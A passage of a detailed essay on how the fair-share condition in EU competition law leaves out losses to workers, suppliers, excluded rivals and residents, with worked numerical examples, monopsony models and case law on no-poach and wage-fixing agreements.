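# Harms to workers, suppliers, excluded rivals and the public that the fair-share test in competition law does not count

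## How the fair-share condition works and whose losses it counts

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits the agreements that firms may make with one another. The European Union's main rule on such agreements is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) allows beneficial ones that meet four conditions. One of these, the fair-share condition, requires that consumers receive "a fair share of the resulting benefit".

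"Consumers" here means the people and firms that use the products the agreement covers. But an agreement can also lower wages at the firms that made it, push down the prices their suppliers receive, keep a newcomer out of the market or send more lorries through a town. These losses have no obvious place in a calculation about buyers. Some may not need one, because another part of competition law, or labour or environmental law, may deal with them. The details of the calculation determine which losses are left out and at what point.

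### What Article 101(1) prohibits

Article 101(1) applies to "undertakings", meaning anyone who carries on an economic activity. It covers their agreements, the decisions of their trade associations, and looser coordination known as concerted practices. It applies only if the coordination could affect trade between member states and has the object or effect of restricting competition. A powerful firm acting alone falls under Article 102, on the abuse of a dominant position.

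A restriction by object is an agreement so likely to do harm that nobody has to prove the harm. Standard examples are price fixing, limiting output and sharing out customers. Agreements other than cartels can also qualify, including those that lead to the exclusion of competitors, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about the rules through which the football bodies FIFA and UEFA controlled new club competitions. For any other agreement, an authority or a claimant has to show an appreciable effect on competition, actual or potential, by comparing the market with how it would have worked without the agreement.

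The European Commission, the EU's executive and its main competition enforcer, set out how it applies these rules in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004). (Article 81 was renumbered Article 101 in 2009, with no other change that matters here.) The Commission looks for higher prices, lower output, worse quality, less variety and less innovation, and it normally has to define a relevant market before it can find these effects.

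A relevant market is the set of products, and the area, within which buyers can readily switch. The usual test is whether a hypothetical single seller of all the products in a proposed set could profitably raise the price by 5 or 10 percent. If a company controlling all the ferries on a route lost money on such an increase because too many passengers moved to the rail tunnel, ferries alone would be too narrow a market, and the tunnel trains would belong in it. Because the test covers only substitutes for the buyer, it doesn't show where else a deckhand could find work or who else would buy the ferry company's worn-out engines. The labour and supply markets can have quite different boundaries from the product market in which the same firms sell.

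### The four conditions and who has to prove them

An agreement that restricts competition can still stand if it satisfies all of the following:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods or services, or promotes technical or economic progress (the efficiency condition).
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit (the fair-share condition).
3. It imposes no restriction that those benefits could do without (indispensability).
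4. It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned (the no-elimination condition).

An agreement that fails any of the four conditions does not qualify for the exception. The list is also exhaustive. The European Commission reads the case law to mean that once an agreement meets all four, the exception cannot depend on anything else, and that the goals of other treaty provisions count only "to the extent that they can be subsumed under the four conditions". There is therefore no separate condition about employment or public health, and a loss that falls under none of the four does not stop an agreement from qualifying, at least under this provision.

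Whoever challenges the agreement must prove the restriction, and the firms defending it must then prove all four conditions. The judges in *European Superleague* asked for "convincing arguments and evidence" and a sufficient probability that the gains are real. They also allowed the burden to shift in practice. If the firms' evidence is strong enough to require an answer and the other side has none, the firms have met their burden of proof.

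Since 2004 firms have not needed the Commission's permission in advance. They assess their own agreements, and if they get it wrong, the offending terms are void. The firms' own lawyers and economists are therefore usually the first to work through the four conditions. The law requires them to have evidence about consumers, but they have no comparable reason to commission a study of how the agreement affects wages.

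In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It has no separate list of exceptions, so courts weigh an agreement's harms and benefits when deciding whether it is prohibited at all. They condemn plain price fixing without further inquiry and judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Under that rule, the plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendant can then justify the agreement by its benefits to competition, and the plaintiff may reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same thing. Since the late 1970s the dominant test has been the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on buyers' prices, quality, choice and innovation, though some economists use the phrase for a broader total that includes profits. The European Commission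 describes the aim of the European rule similarly, as protecting competition in order to enhance consumer welfare and allocate resources efficiently.

The two systems are therefore closer on whose interests count than their wording suggests. They differ more on who has the burden of proof, and a European firm with a restrictive agreement has more to prove.

### The assessment step by step

The European Commission's method takes the conditions out of order, testing indispensability before the fair share. A restriction that isn't needed to achieve the benefits is unlawful anyway, so its effects should not be weighed against them. The method then assesses the remaining restrictions in roughly six steps.

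The fair-share condition requires that consumers be compensated for the harm that the restriction of competition causes them. Suppose two manufacturers agree to close their older plants and share a new one. If the case against them is that prices will rise, the calculation includes the price rise but not the effect of the closures on the towns around the old plants. Even if that effect follows directly from the agreement, it is not a restriction of competition.

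The Commission counts "all direct or indirect users of the products covered by the agreement" as consumers. These include wholesalers, retailers, members of the public and producers that use the products as an input, such as a steelworks that uses coal. The Commission then restates the definition more narrowly, as the customers of the parties to the agreement and subsequent purchasers. The parties themselves do not count, even where they use the product.

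The class of consumers includes buyers all the way down the supply chain, from the parties' own customers to the last buyer, but it does not include the parties' suppliers. The guidelines' treatment of joint purchasing, where firms agree on what they will buy and how, is an example. The sellers in these agreements may be farmers or parts makers, but the European Commission focuses on consumers in the downstream market, where the firms resell. If the parties pay growers less and charge shoppers the same, the growers' loss does not count, because they are not customers of anyone in the agreement. A grower who also buys the finished jam counts only as a buyer, for the agreement's effect on the price of the jam.

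Only objective benefits qualify, meaning benefits that are more than private advantages to the parties. The Commission gives the example of firms that fix prices, sell less and so spend less on production. That saving does not count because it comes only from making less. A firm claiming a benefit has to explain what it is, how the agreement causes it, how likely and how large it is, and when it will arrive. The causal link must normally be direct, so a claim that higher profits will pay for more research that eventually helps consumers is generally too remote.

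Some benefits are lower costs, and others are better or newer products. The Commission concedes that putting a figure on the benefits of better or newer products "necessarily requires value judgment", and it asks firms for estimates only as far as is reasonably possible.

A cost saving helps buyers only if the firms pass it on. In standard economic theory, a profit-maximising firm sets its price according to the cost of producing one more unit, so savings on each unit tend to lower prices. Savings on fixed costs, such as those from scrapping a spare production line, give the firm no direct reason to charge less. Pass-on also depends on how strong the remaining competition is and how demand responds to price. Even if firms pass on the whole saving, prices may fall only slightly. In the Commission's example, production costs fall by 6 percent but make up only a third of the costs behind the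 price, so the price falls by 2 percent.

**Discount what comes later.** Buyers often pay more at once and benefit afterwards. The Commission treats €100 saved today as worth more than €100 saved in a year, and requires firms to discount future gains at a rate reflecting inflation and lost interest. Writing *B* for the benefit to consumers in year *t*, *H* for the harm to them in that year and *r* for the discount rate, the comparison is

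$$\sum_t \frac{B_t - H_t}{(1+r)^t} \geq 0.$$

To meet the fair-share condition, an agreement's net effect on the consumers it affects must, in the Commission's words, "at least be neutral". On this full-compensation reading, the parties must offset any harm to those consumers but need not share the gains beyond that. If an agreement creates €100m of benefits and harms buyers by €5m, passing on €5m is enough, and the parties may keep the rest.

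The European Commission also looks at the overall impact on consumers in the relevant market, without asking whether each of them is better off. It applies a sliding scale, under which a more severe restriction requires larger gains and more pass-on to consumers. In one of its examples, cooperation between two tyre makers brings a substantially safer tyre to market three years earlier but also lets them raise prices by 5 percent. The Commission thinks the benefit of getting the tyre earlier probably outweighs the price increase.

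### A worked example

In this invented example, several manufacturers agree on a common design for a household product. They sell ten million units a year both before and after the agreement, so there are no lost or extra sales to count. The price rises by €0.50 a unit, and the new design is worth €0.70 more to the buyer. Buyers therefore gain €0.20 a unit, or €2m a year. The table shows the other effects for the same year.

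| Group | Gain or loss | Does it enter the fair-share calculation? |
|---|---:|---|
| Buyers of the product | +€2.0m | Yes |
| The manufacturers in the agreement | +€4.0m | No |
| Their workers | −€3.0m | No |
| Their suppliers | −€2.0m | No |
| An entrant whom the design shuts out | −€1.0m | No |
| Residents near the new plant | −€1.5m | No |
| **Sum of all six** | **−€1.5m** | |

The agreement satisfies the fair-share condition because buyers gain €2m, and full compensation requires only that they be no worse off. The Commission's method does not require any other line to be counted. The four groups listed below the manufacturers lose €7.5m in total, and all six lines add up to a net loss of €1.5m.

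The example tests only the fair-share condition and does not settle whether the agreement as a whole is lawful under Article 101. The other three conditions still apply, and a design that shuts out an entrant may well fail the indispensability or no-elimination condition. The workers' loss might also come from a separate unlawful agreement.

The six lines also hide a difference between kinds of loss. Suppose the whole of the workers' and suppliers' losses is lower pay and lower prices, which the manufacturers pocket. Then the manufacturers take in €5m from the price increase, €3m from wages and €2m from suppliers. To end up only €4m ahead, they must be spending €6m more on making the better product. Wages and supply prices are then transfers, and they cancel when everyone's account goes into the sum. What makes the total negative is that an improvement worth €7m costs €6m to produce, a surplus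 of €1m, while the entrant and the residents lose €2.5m. A reader who cares only about the grand total should therefore worry about the entrant and the residents. A reader who minds a €3m pay cut because of who bears it will get no help from the grand total. (If lower wages also led people to leave their jobs, part of the workers' loss would be a true loss of output. Fixed quantities rule that out here, and they are a generous assumption.)

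The condition responds to the size and timing of buyers' gains. If the new design were worth €0.45 to buyers, they would lose €0.05 a unit and the agreement would fail, even if workers had gained €10m from it. The condition can therefore block agreements that do good outside the market, as well as pass ones that do harm there. The agreement would also fail if buyers paid the extra €0.50 now and the improvement worth €0.70 arrived seven years later, because a discount rate of 5 percent would reduce its present value to slightly under €0.50.

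The average improvement could also stay at €0.70 while buyers value the new design differently. If six million units go to people who value it at €1.10 and four million to people who value it at €0.10, the first group gains €3.6m and the second loses €1.6m. The net gain is still €2m, so the agreement still passes under the guidelines, even though some of the buyers covered by the condition can lose without compensation.

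### Benefits that arise in another market

The table covers one group of buyers in one market. Real agreements often help one group of customers and hurt another, and the European Commission is cautious about setting one group's gains against the other's losses. In principle, the benefits must arise in the same relevant market as the harm, so an improvement to cars does not normally justify harm to lorry drivers. Benefits in a related market may count if the consumers are substantially the same, as when shippers buy sea transport and inland haulage as a bundle.

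Two judgments have kept that rule in dispute. One is the Court of First Instance's *GlaxoSmithKline Services v Commission* (2006). GlaxoSmithKline's Spanish subsidiary had sold 82 medicines to wholesalers at two prices. It charged the official Spanish maximum for medicines for Spanish patients whose treatment the state paid for, and a price it set itself for all other sales, including exports. The scheme discouraged wholesalers from buying cheaply in Spain and reselling in Britain. The company argued that these resales deprived it of money it needed to develop new drugs. Purchasers who would have bought the cheaper imports bore the loss, whereas a new drug might help quite different patients years later.

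On appeal in 2009, the Court of Justice sent the agreement back to the Commission for reassessment. It said the efficiency condition requires "appreciable objective advantages" (quoted on the competition-law blog Chilling Competition, 2009), as opposed to advantages for the parties themselves. The Court also took a broad view of what the prohibition protects. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *ECJ confirms that GSK distribution arrangements must be reassessed by Commission*, read the ruling as casting some doubt on enforcement priorities that had centred on consumer harm. However, that broader purpose concerns what Article 101(1) prohibits and does not change the meaning of "consumers" in Article 101(3).

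The second case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014). When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card and recovers it from the shop. Mastercard's banks collectively set a default fee, which set a minimum for what shops paid. This harmed shops, while the claimed benefits went largely to cardholders, who are customers in a separate but connected market. The Court had to decide whether the cardholders' benefits counted.

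The judges held that in a two-sided system such as a card network, an authority has to consider the advantages on both sides. But advantages to cardholders cannot justify the fee alone without proof of appreciable objective advantages for shops, particularly where the two groups of consumers are not substantially the same. Mastercard lost because it had not proved any such advantages for shops. The judges added that shops had to benefit too, but not necessarily as much as cardholders.

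The Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), drew substantially on these two rulings. Its *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?* concludes that benefits outside the market count towards compensating the consumers whom an agreement harms, especially if the consumers who benefit are substantially the same as those harmed. It also concludes that benefits to other consumers count towards a fair share for consumers overall, and that the harmed consumers need only receive appreciable objective advantages, not full compensation. ACM has also argued from the text of Article 101(3) that a fair share is less than everything and always depends on context, and that the Commission's policy is bad for Europe's climate goals. An agreement on cleaner production tends to raise costs for a few buyers while mostly benefiting other people.

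Suppose instead that the design in the example is worth only €0.30 to buyers, so that they lose €2m after the €0.50 price rise, while users of a connected product gain €3m. The agreement fails under the Commission's guidelines unless the two groups are substantially the same people. It could pass on the ACM's reading, because the buyers did get something of value, the better design, and the other users' €3m gain exceeds their loss.

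The wording of *MasterCard* gives the ACM some support. The judges said that the combined advantages on both sides of the market could have justified the fee even if the shops' own advantages, though appreciable, were too small to make up for their losses. That seems hard to reconcile with a strict rule that the harmed group must end up no worse off. But the judges were discussing a hypothetical situation and applying the efficiency condition. They also did not expressly reject the Commission's argument that a fair share must at least reach the customers whom the restriction harms. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the point remains open in law. It is less open as policy than it was, because Rosenboom (2024) reports that the ACM has indicated it will align its approach with the Commission's.

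American law went further than either of them for card networks. Boyle and von Eitzen Peretz (2019) explain that in *Ohio v. American Express* the US Supreme Court treated the two sides of a card network as a single market and required courts to consider the effects on both. Higher charges to shops were therefore not enough to prove harm to competition. The American approach combines shops and cardholders from the start, whereas the European judges wanted some benefit for shops before looking at cardholders' gains.

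This debate concerns only conflicts among buyers, or between buyers and people who benefit from an agreement. None of the ACM's three conclusions concerns people who lose from an agreement without using anything it covers.

### Football players among the users

A passage in *European Superleague* seems at first to count the losses of some groups that the fair-share test otherwise leaves out. FIFA and UEFA required their prior approval for new club competitions and threatened clubs and players who took part in unapproved ones. The judges held that such rules restrict competition by object when they lack transparent and non-discriminatory criteria. They then explained what FIFA and UEFA would have to prove under Article 101(3).

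The gains must benefit "all users" in the different sectors or markets concerned, whether they are traders, intermediate consumers or end consumers. Since the rules could affect several categories of user, the Madrid court that had asked for the ruling would have to determine whether, and how far, the rules benefited each one. The judges listed the categories: national associations, professional and amateur clubs, professional and amateur players, young players, and spectators and television viewers.

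Professional players earn wages, as warehouse workers do. If a player is a "user" whose position a court must check, perhaps a warehouse worker is one too, and the calculation should include the workers' line in the table.

The passage probably does not support so broad a reading. The product at issue was the organisation and marketing of football competitions, which clubs and players use in the sense that they take part, much as a trader uses a marketplace. The warehouse worker who packs the household product does not use it in that sense. The judges presented their formula as following from earlier case law, including *MasterCard*, and gave no sign of announcing a new class of beneficiaries. The word "users" is also less new than it looks in English, because the French text of Article 101(3) has always said *utilisateurs* where the English says "consumers".

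Treating players as users does not fit easily with another part of *European Superleague*, where the court described clubs and players as "the resources available in the market" that a rival organiser would need to call on. The court therefore treats players as inputs when considering how the rules keep rivals out, and as users when considering who must benefit. It does not explain how someone can be both, or what other suppliers of labour would have to show to get the same treatment. A worker whose access to work depends on the rules under review, such as a courier on a platform or a musician who needs a licensing body, has a much better argument for being counted as a user than the employee of an ordinary manufacturer.

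The requirement to look at each category may matter more than the list. The guidelines let gains to some buyers offset losses to others in the same market. If a court must find a favourable impact on each category of user, gains to viewers cannot simply offset losses to young players. In the example with divided buyers, the losing buyers, who account for four million units, might then have a complaint, provided that they formed a recognisable category and were not just people who happened to dislike the new design. It is unclear how finely a court would draw the categories.

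### Outside benefits have a way in

In 2023 the Commission opened the calculation to some benefits from beyond the market by adding a chapter on sustainability agreements to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Little, Berg and colleagues explain in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* that firms may now rely on collective benefits, which reach a wider part of society, so far as consumers in the relevant market are among those who benefit. The firms must describe the benefit, define who receives it, show that consumers in the market belong to that group or substantially overlap with it, and show that those consumers' share of the benefit outweighs their harm.

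The procedure has no matching step for losses. Suppose a third of the residents' €1.5m loss in the table falls on people who also buy the product. The noise from the new plant then harms those buyers by €0.5m, but nothing in the procedure requires the manufacturers to deduct it. If the plant had instead made the neighbourhood quieter, and residents had gained €1.5m, the manufacturers could have tried to claim the buyers' €0.5m as a collective benefit. Under the guidelines, the harm that firms must make good is harm from the restriction of competition, which noise is not. A determined claimant could still argue that the "overall impact" on consumers must include what happens to them as neighbours, but even that argument would not cover the other €1m, which falls on residents who buy nothing.

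The asymmetry is limited, because some losses outside the market do count. If an agreement restricts competition in a second market and raises prices there, the European Commission assesses that market separately, and it does not normally let gains to consumers in an unrelated market excuse the harm. The fair-share condition does not count losses to people who are not consumers in any affected market, or losses that do not come from a restriction of competition. Firms that carry the burden of proof have good reason to look for collective benefits they can document, but nobody applying the condition is responsible for looking for the corresponding losses.

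## Lower wages from agreements among employers

The workers in the household-product example lost €3m in pay, and the fair-share calculation did not count that loss. An employer that cuts pay on its own risks losing staff to competitors, but employers can reduce that risk by acting together. They can fix wages or make a no-poach agreement, in which each promises not to hire, or at least not to approach, the others' employees. Workers then have fewer outside offers to bargain with, while customers may notice nothing.

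### How an agreement pushes wages down

Monopsony power is a buyer's power to lower the price of labour or supplies by buying less of them. The textbook case is a mining town with a single mine, but employers in a large city can have some of this power too, because a new job takes time to find and may be farther from home, so some workers stay when their pay falls. In a perfectly competitive market nearly all of them would quit, but Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* estimates that 10 to 20 percent would.

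Let *w(L)* be the hourly wage that attracts *L* workers, and *R(L)* the revenue they bring in. A single employer, or a group acting as one, chooses *L* to make *R(L) − w(L)L* as large as possible. At the best choice, the revenue from one more worker equals the cost of hiring that worker:

$$R'(L) = w(L) + L\,w'(L).$$

The left side is the marginal revenue product of labour, *MRP*. The right side has two parts because the employer pays everyone the same wage. Attracting one more person means paying that person and also giving a small raise to everybody already there. Subtracting the wage from both sides and dividing by it gives the markdown:

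$$\frac{MRP - w}{w} = \frac{L\,w'(L)}{w} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here ε is the elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage of workers an employer loses when it cuts pay by 1 percent. If workers leave easily, ε is large and the markdown is close to zero.

Suppose each worker in a town adds €30 an hour to revenue, and employers must offer an hourly wage of *w* = 10 + *L*/10 to attract *L* workers. Competing employers bid the wage up to €30 and hire 200 people. If they form a cartel, one more worker costs them 10 + *L*/5, which reaches €30 at 100 workers, so they stop hiring there and pay €20. The elasticity of labour supply at that point is 2 and the markdown is (30 − 20)/20, or one half, as the formula requires.

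The 100 people who keep their jobs lose €10 an hour each, and this €1,000 goes to the employers. The other 100 were willing to work for between €20 and €30 an hour and would have received €30, so they lose €5 an hour each on average. Nobody gains this €500. A third of the workers' total loss of €1,500 an hour is therefore a real loss of output, whereas in the household-product example the whole pay cut was a transfer because quantities were fixed.

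### The same pay cut with and without a price rise

Suppose each worker makes one unit an hour and the town's firms sell in a much wider market, where nothing they do changes the price of €30. The cartel halves the town's output, other producers replace it, and buyers get the same quantity at the same price.

Suppose the same firms are also the only sellers to local customers, who will pay 70 − *L*/5 for each of *L* units. With competition, the firms still employ 200 workers at a wage of €30, and the price is €30. If the firms act as one, they take into account that each extra sale lowers the price of all the others, so an extra worker brings in only 70 − 2*L*/5. This equals the cost of hiring an extra worker when the firms employ 100. The wage is again €20, but the price is now €50.

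| Effect of the agreement, per hour | Firms sell in a wider market | Firms are the only local sellers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers employed | 200 → 100 | 200 → 100 |
| Wage | €30 → €20 | €30 → €20 |
| Price to buyers | €30 → €30 | €30 → €50 |
| Workers | −€1,500 | −€1,500 |
| Employers | +€1,000 | +€3,000 |
| Buyers | €0 | −€3,000 |
| **Sum** | **−€500** | **−€1,500** |

The workers do equally badly in both cases, but only the local sellers have to compensate anyone under the fair-share condition. The exporting firms would still fail the efficiency condition if they had only cut wages. But if their agreement also included an improvement worth €1 an hour to buyers, it would meet the fair-share condition however much the workers lost.

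Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz (2024), three Commission officials, argue in the policy brief *Antitrust in Labour Markets* that wage-fixing reduces output and raises consumer prices as a side effect. They derive this from the standard monopsony model, other things being equal. The argument holds where the employers supply enough of the product market to affect the price. A region's only two hospital groups might supply that much, but a few exporters of car parts probably would not.

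Pay can also fall without any fall in hiring. When a worker bargains individually, her main leverage is an offer from another employer. A no-poach agreement removes that offer, so the employer can keep her for less money. Output and prices need not change, even if the employer is the only local seller of its product.

In the monopsony model, buyers don't gain from the lower wages. The cartel pays €20, but one more worker would still cost it €30, so it has no reason to expand and charge less. If pay falls without a fall in hiring, some of the saving might reach buyers. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the US Supreme Court left open whether such a gain could legally excuse the workers' loss.

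### How large the losses are

The best-documented no-poach agreements affected highly paid workers. From at least 2005 to 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar each had a secret agreement with at least one other firm in the group. Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, reproduces an exchange in which Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Eric Schmidt of Google about a Google recruiter. Schmidt apologised and wrote that the recruiter would lose her job within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley.

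A US Department of Justice investigation broke up the agreements in 2009, so Gibson could compare pay during and after them. He used salary reports that workers posted on Glassdoor between 2007 and 2018. He compared the eight firms with others in the same industries, most often Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, and controlled for differences between jobs. Salaries at the eight firms were about 5 percent lower under the agreements and had caught up by 2012. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson 2024) puts the salary effect at 5.6 percent. Stock bonuses were about 40 percent lower, though the data on them were much less complete. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* uses his results to estimate that workers lost about $28,000 each over five years, or at least $3.1 billion in total. The firms paid $435 million to settle the workers'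 claims, about a seventh of that total.

The salary reports begin two years after the agreements did, so they can't show what the pay gap was beforehand. If pay at Apple and Google would have grown faster than at Cisco after 2009 anyway, Gibson's method attributes some of that growth to the end of the agreements and overstates the harm. But Microsoft had less reason to raise salaries while Google was holding its own down. If that lowered Microsoft's pay too, as is likely, the comparison understates the harm.

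Gibson describes the lost earnings as a transfer from labour to the owners of other inputs, such as capital. He does not estimate an effect on the prices of phones or software. Any effect may have been small, because most of an engineer's salary is a fixed cost that does not depend on how many copies a program sells. Slower innovation is a more plausible harm to buyers, but it would be very hard to measure.

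Mergers provide a different kind of evidence. They aren't the sort of agreement Article 101 mainly deals with, but they also reduce the number of employers bidding for a worker. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, Prager and Schmitt (2021) compared wage growth in places with American hospital mergers to wage growth in similar places without them. They sorted the 84 mergers by how much each raised employer concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the employers' percentage shares. When only hospitals are counted as employers, the average rise in the top quarter was 2,764 points, about the same as when two hospitals with 37 percent each merge.

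Wages fell behind only after mergers in that top quarter, and only for some workers. Microeconomic Insights' *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth* reports a shortfall over the following four years of 6.8 percent for nursing and pharmacy workers and 4.0 percent for skilled staff in non-medical jobs. The study detected no loss for cafeteria workers and others who could easily find work outside hospitals. Mergers between hospitals in separate labour markets had no effect on wages, which makes new management a less likely cause. Strong unions appeared to reduce the losses. The economists found no fall in employment, so individual bargaining may explain the results better than the textbook monopsony model, although the employment estimates were noisy.

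Other studies have found smaller effects on wages. In an earlier version of their paper, Prager and Schmitt (2019) cite DePasquale (2018), which detected no effect on average salaries over nearly three decades of hospital mergers, and Currie and colleagues (2005), who found that nurses' wages held steady but the nurses worked harder. Harder work for the same pay is also a loss, but it does not show up in wage data. Neither study separated the mergers that raised concentration a lot from those that barely changed it, so a small average effect is compatible with a large effect in a few towns.

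Direct estimates of the markdown vary just as widely. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) estimated that the marginal revenue product at American manufacturing plants averages 1.53 times the wage, a markdown of 0.53, which is close to the cartel's markdown in the example. Azar, Berry and Marinescu (2022) used applications on a job website to estimate that the elasticity of labor supply facing a single firm is about 4.8, which implies a markdown of 0.21.

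These figures describe the power that employers have on their own, so they aren't estimates of the harm from collusion. Many nurses would leave one hospital for another, but far fewer would leave nursing. When all the hospitals in a town act together, the relevant elasticity is that of the whole local market, which Azar and his co-authors estimate to be well below 1. Applied mechanically, the formula would then give a marginal revenue product more than twice the wage. Gibson's 5.6 percent is a far smaller effect, presumably because Amazon, Microsoft and many others outside the eight firms were still free to hire.

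### How the Commission and the Court treat these agreements

Article 101(1) does cover harm in labour markets. It prohibits agreements to fix purchase prices or share "sources of supply". Aresu and colleagues classify wage-fixing as purchase-price fixing and no-poach agreements as sharing sources of supply. They regard both as normally restricting competition by object, like the cartels in which tobacco processors fixed what they paid for raw tobacco. On their reading, an authority needs to examine only competition for workers, not the product market. It could therefore prohibit the exporters' agreement in the table even though no buyer pays more.

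Employers have a respectable defence for some no-poach agreements. A firm may be unwilling to train people if a rival will hire them as soon as they finish. The three officials reply that the same agreement makes employees less willing to invest in their own skills, so the net effect is uncertain. They add that firms have milder options, such as asking a leaver to repay a reasonable share of the training costs. Another is a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from moving to a competitor and generally falls outside Article 101 because an employee isn't an undertaking. The officials prefer it because the employee can see the clause and ask for money in return. That is a fair point about secrecy, but a non-compete can restrict a worker far more than an agreement between two employers not to approach her.

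*Coordination in labour markets* (2025), by the economic consultancy RBB, calls instead for case-by-case assessment of such agreements, including their effects on consumers. Looking at the facts of each case seems sensible, but if authorities had to show harm to consumers, they could do nothing about the exporters.

The European Commission issued its first decision against a no-poach agreement in June 2025. Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery group, had bought a minority stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo in July 2018. According to the Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025), the shareholder agreements barred each company from hiring the other's managers and key staff. In October 2018 the two companies also agreed not to approach any of each other's employees, with no end date and throughout the European Economic Area. The agreement did not cover delivery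 riders. The companies exchanged confidential information about prices and strategy as well, and from 2020 they divided up national markets.

The Commission found that each of the three practices restricted competition by object. It rejected the idea that the no-hire clauses were a necessary part of the investment. It fined Delivery Hero €223.285m and Glovo €105.732m, after a 10 percent reduction for settling, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *Antitrust risk of no-poach arrangements and minority shareholdings*. Fortune (2025) reported that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the case important because Delivery Hero had used its minority stake to make the conduct easier. The Commission listed reduced opportunities for employees among the harms of such cartels.

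The Commission treated the three practices as a single infringement and set one fine for each company, based on sales of online orders and deliveries rather than payroll. The fines therefore don't show how much it thinks a no-poach agreement costs workers. A case about no-poach agreements alone may come from data centre construction, where the Commission inspected companies in late 2024 over suspected agreements of this kind, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fair Wages, Fair Play* (2024).

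The Court of Justice had already dealt with hiring restrictions in a football case in October 2024. Lassana Diarra, a French midfielder, had left Lokomotiv Moscow in a contract dispute. Under FIFA's rules, a club that signed a player in his position could become jointly liable for the compensation he owed, and FIFA could bar it from registering new players. The Belgian club Charleroi wanted to sign him but would not take that risk. The Court held that the rules restricted competition by object and likened them to a no-poach agreement. It also considered the breadth and permanence of the rules an obstacle to finding them indispensable, so the case did not depend on who the consumers were or what share they received.

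The Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the subject in April 2026 with *CD Tondela and Others*, which the law firm Ashurst describes as the Court's first ruling on a standalone no-poach agreement. When Covid-19 stopped the 2019/2020 season, Portuguese football clubs announced that none of them would sign a player who had ended his contract because of the pandemic. The Court explained the harm in terms of workers as well as efficiency. It said such agreements divide players artificially among the clubs and, by limiting where players can go, weaken their bargaining position even against their current employer, which can indirectly affect their pay.

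The agreement also served to keep squads stable so that the season could resume fairly, an aim the judges described as favourable to competition. They left the decision to the Portuguese court, telling it to treat the agreement as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context gave precise reasons not to. If that court finds a restriction by object, the clubs cannot defend the agreement as a proportionate way to pursue a public interest. They would have to rely on Article 101(3), which requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.

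### Who the consumers are when the market is for labour

If the product is labour, its direct users are the employers, who don't count as consumers because they are parties to the agreement. The only users left are the people who buy what the workers make, and they are customers in a different market from the one where the agreement restricted competition.

Aresu and colleagues rely on that gap to argue that wage-fixing and no-poach agreements are unlikely to qualify for the exception. They cite the Commission's general rule that benefits must arise in the same market as the harm, and its refusal to count savings that come merely from exercising market power. They add that even if lower wages did count as a saving, firms would be likely to pass it on only if labour was a substantial variable cost. This reasoning protects workers mostly by rejecting the employers' claimed benefits, so nobody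 has to work out what the workers lost.

An agreement with a real benefit would be harder to judge. Suppose two engineering firms promise not to hire each other's trainees for two years, and each trains more people as a result. The trainees lose €1m in pay, while the firms' customers get better workmanship worth €300,000 to them at no extra charge. The fair-share condition is met if "consumers" means those customers. But if the same-market rule applies strictly, their gain doesn't count and the agreement fails, even if the trainees supported it.

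A third possibility is to treat the workers as the consumers. The condition would then require the training to be worth at least €1m to the trainees, perhaps through higher pay later in their careers. This reading fits the purpose of the condition best, since the Commission's own method compensates the people whom the restriction of competition harms, but it fits the wording worst, because a trainee doesn't use her own labour in any ordinary sense. *European Superleague* gives it only a little support by including football players among the users.

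Prager and Schmitt suggest another way to reach a similar result in merger cases. Workers are also consumers, and a pay cut leaves them less to spend, so an authority could count their loss without abandoning the consumer welfare standard. But this argument would extend the standard to nearly every loss of income, including shareholders' losses. It also doesn't match the Commission's method, which gives a nurse's lower pay no more weight than the grower's lower price for jam fruit.

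### Why workers may bargain together

A trade union that negotiates one wage for a whole industry acts much like a cartel of sellers, and the employers it negotiates with are competitors agreeing on a cost. The Court of Justice considered such agreements in *Albany* (1999), after a Dutch textile company objected to compulsory membership of an industry pension fund that employers and unions had set up. The Court accepted that collective agreements inherently restrict competition to some degree, but found that prohibiting them would seriously undermine the treaty's social policy aims. Agreements therefore fall outside Article 101(1) if they result from collective negotiations between employers and workers and aim to improve pay or working conditions.

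A collective agreement of this kind does not have to meet the four conditions, so nobody asks whether customers get a fair share. The Court has since extended the protection to people who are self-employed on paper but work like employees. In 2022 the Commission issued guidelines on collective agreements for self-employed people without staff.

The monopsony example also gives an economic reason for the exemption. Suppose the workers facing the cartel that pays €20 negotiate a wage of €25. The employers can no longer lower everyone's pay by hiring fewer people, so they hire all 150 who are willing to work at that wage. Pay and employment both rise, which recovers €375 of the €500 lost. The argument doesn't extend to wages above €30, because these employers would then hire nobody. The *Albany* exemption doesn't depend on this argument, and it protects a union equally in a fully competitive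 labour market.

The Portuguese football dispute shows how much workers' consent matters in law. On 7 April 2020, the day the First Division clubs announced their no-hire rule, the league reported that the players' union had agreed to extend expiring contracts to the end of the delayed season. In June the league and the union wrote the extension into their collective agreement, along with the clubs' duty to keep paying monthly salaries. The extension and the no-hire rule both helped to keep squads together, but the clubs had adopted the no-hire rule without the players, and that was the measure the competition authority suspended and later condemned.

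### Agreements that raise wages

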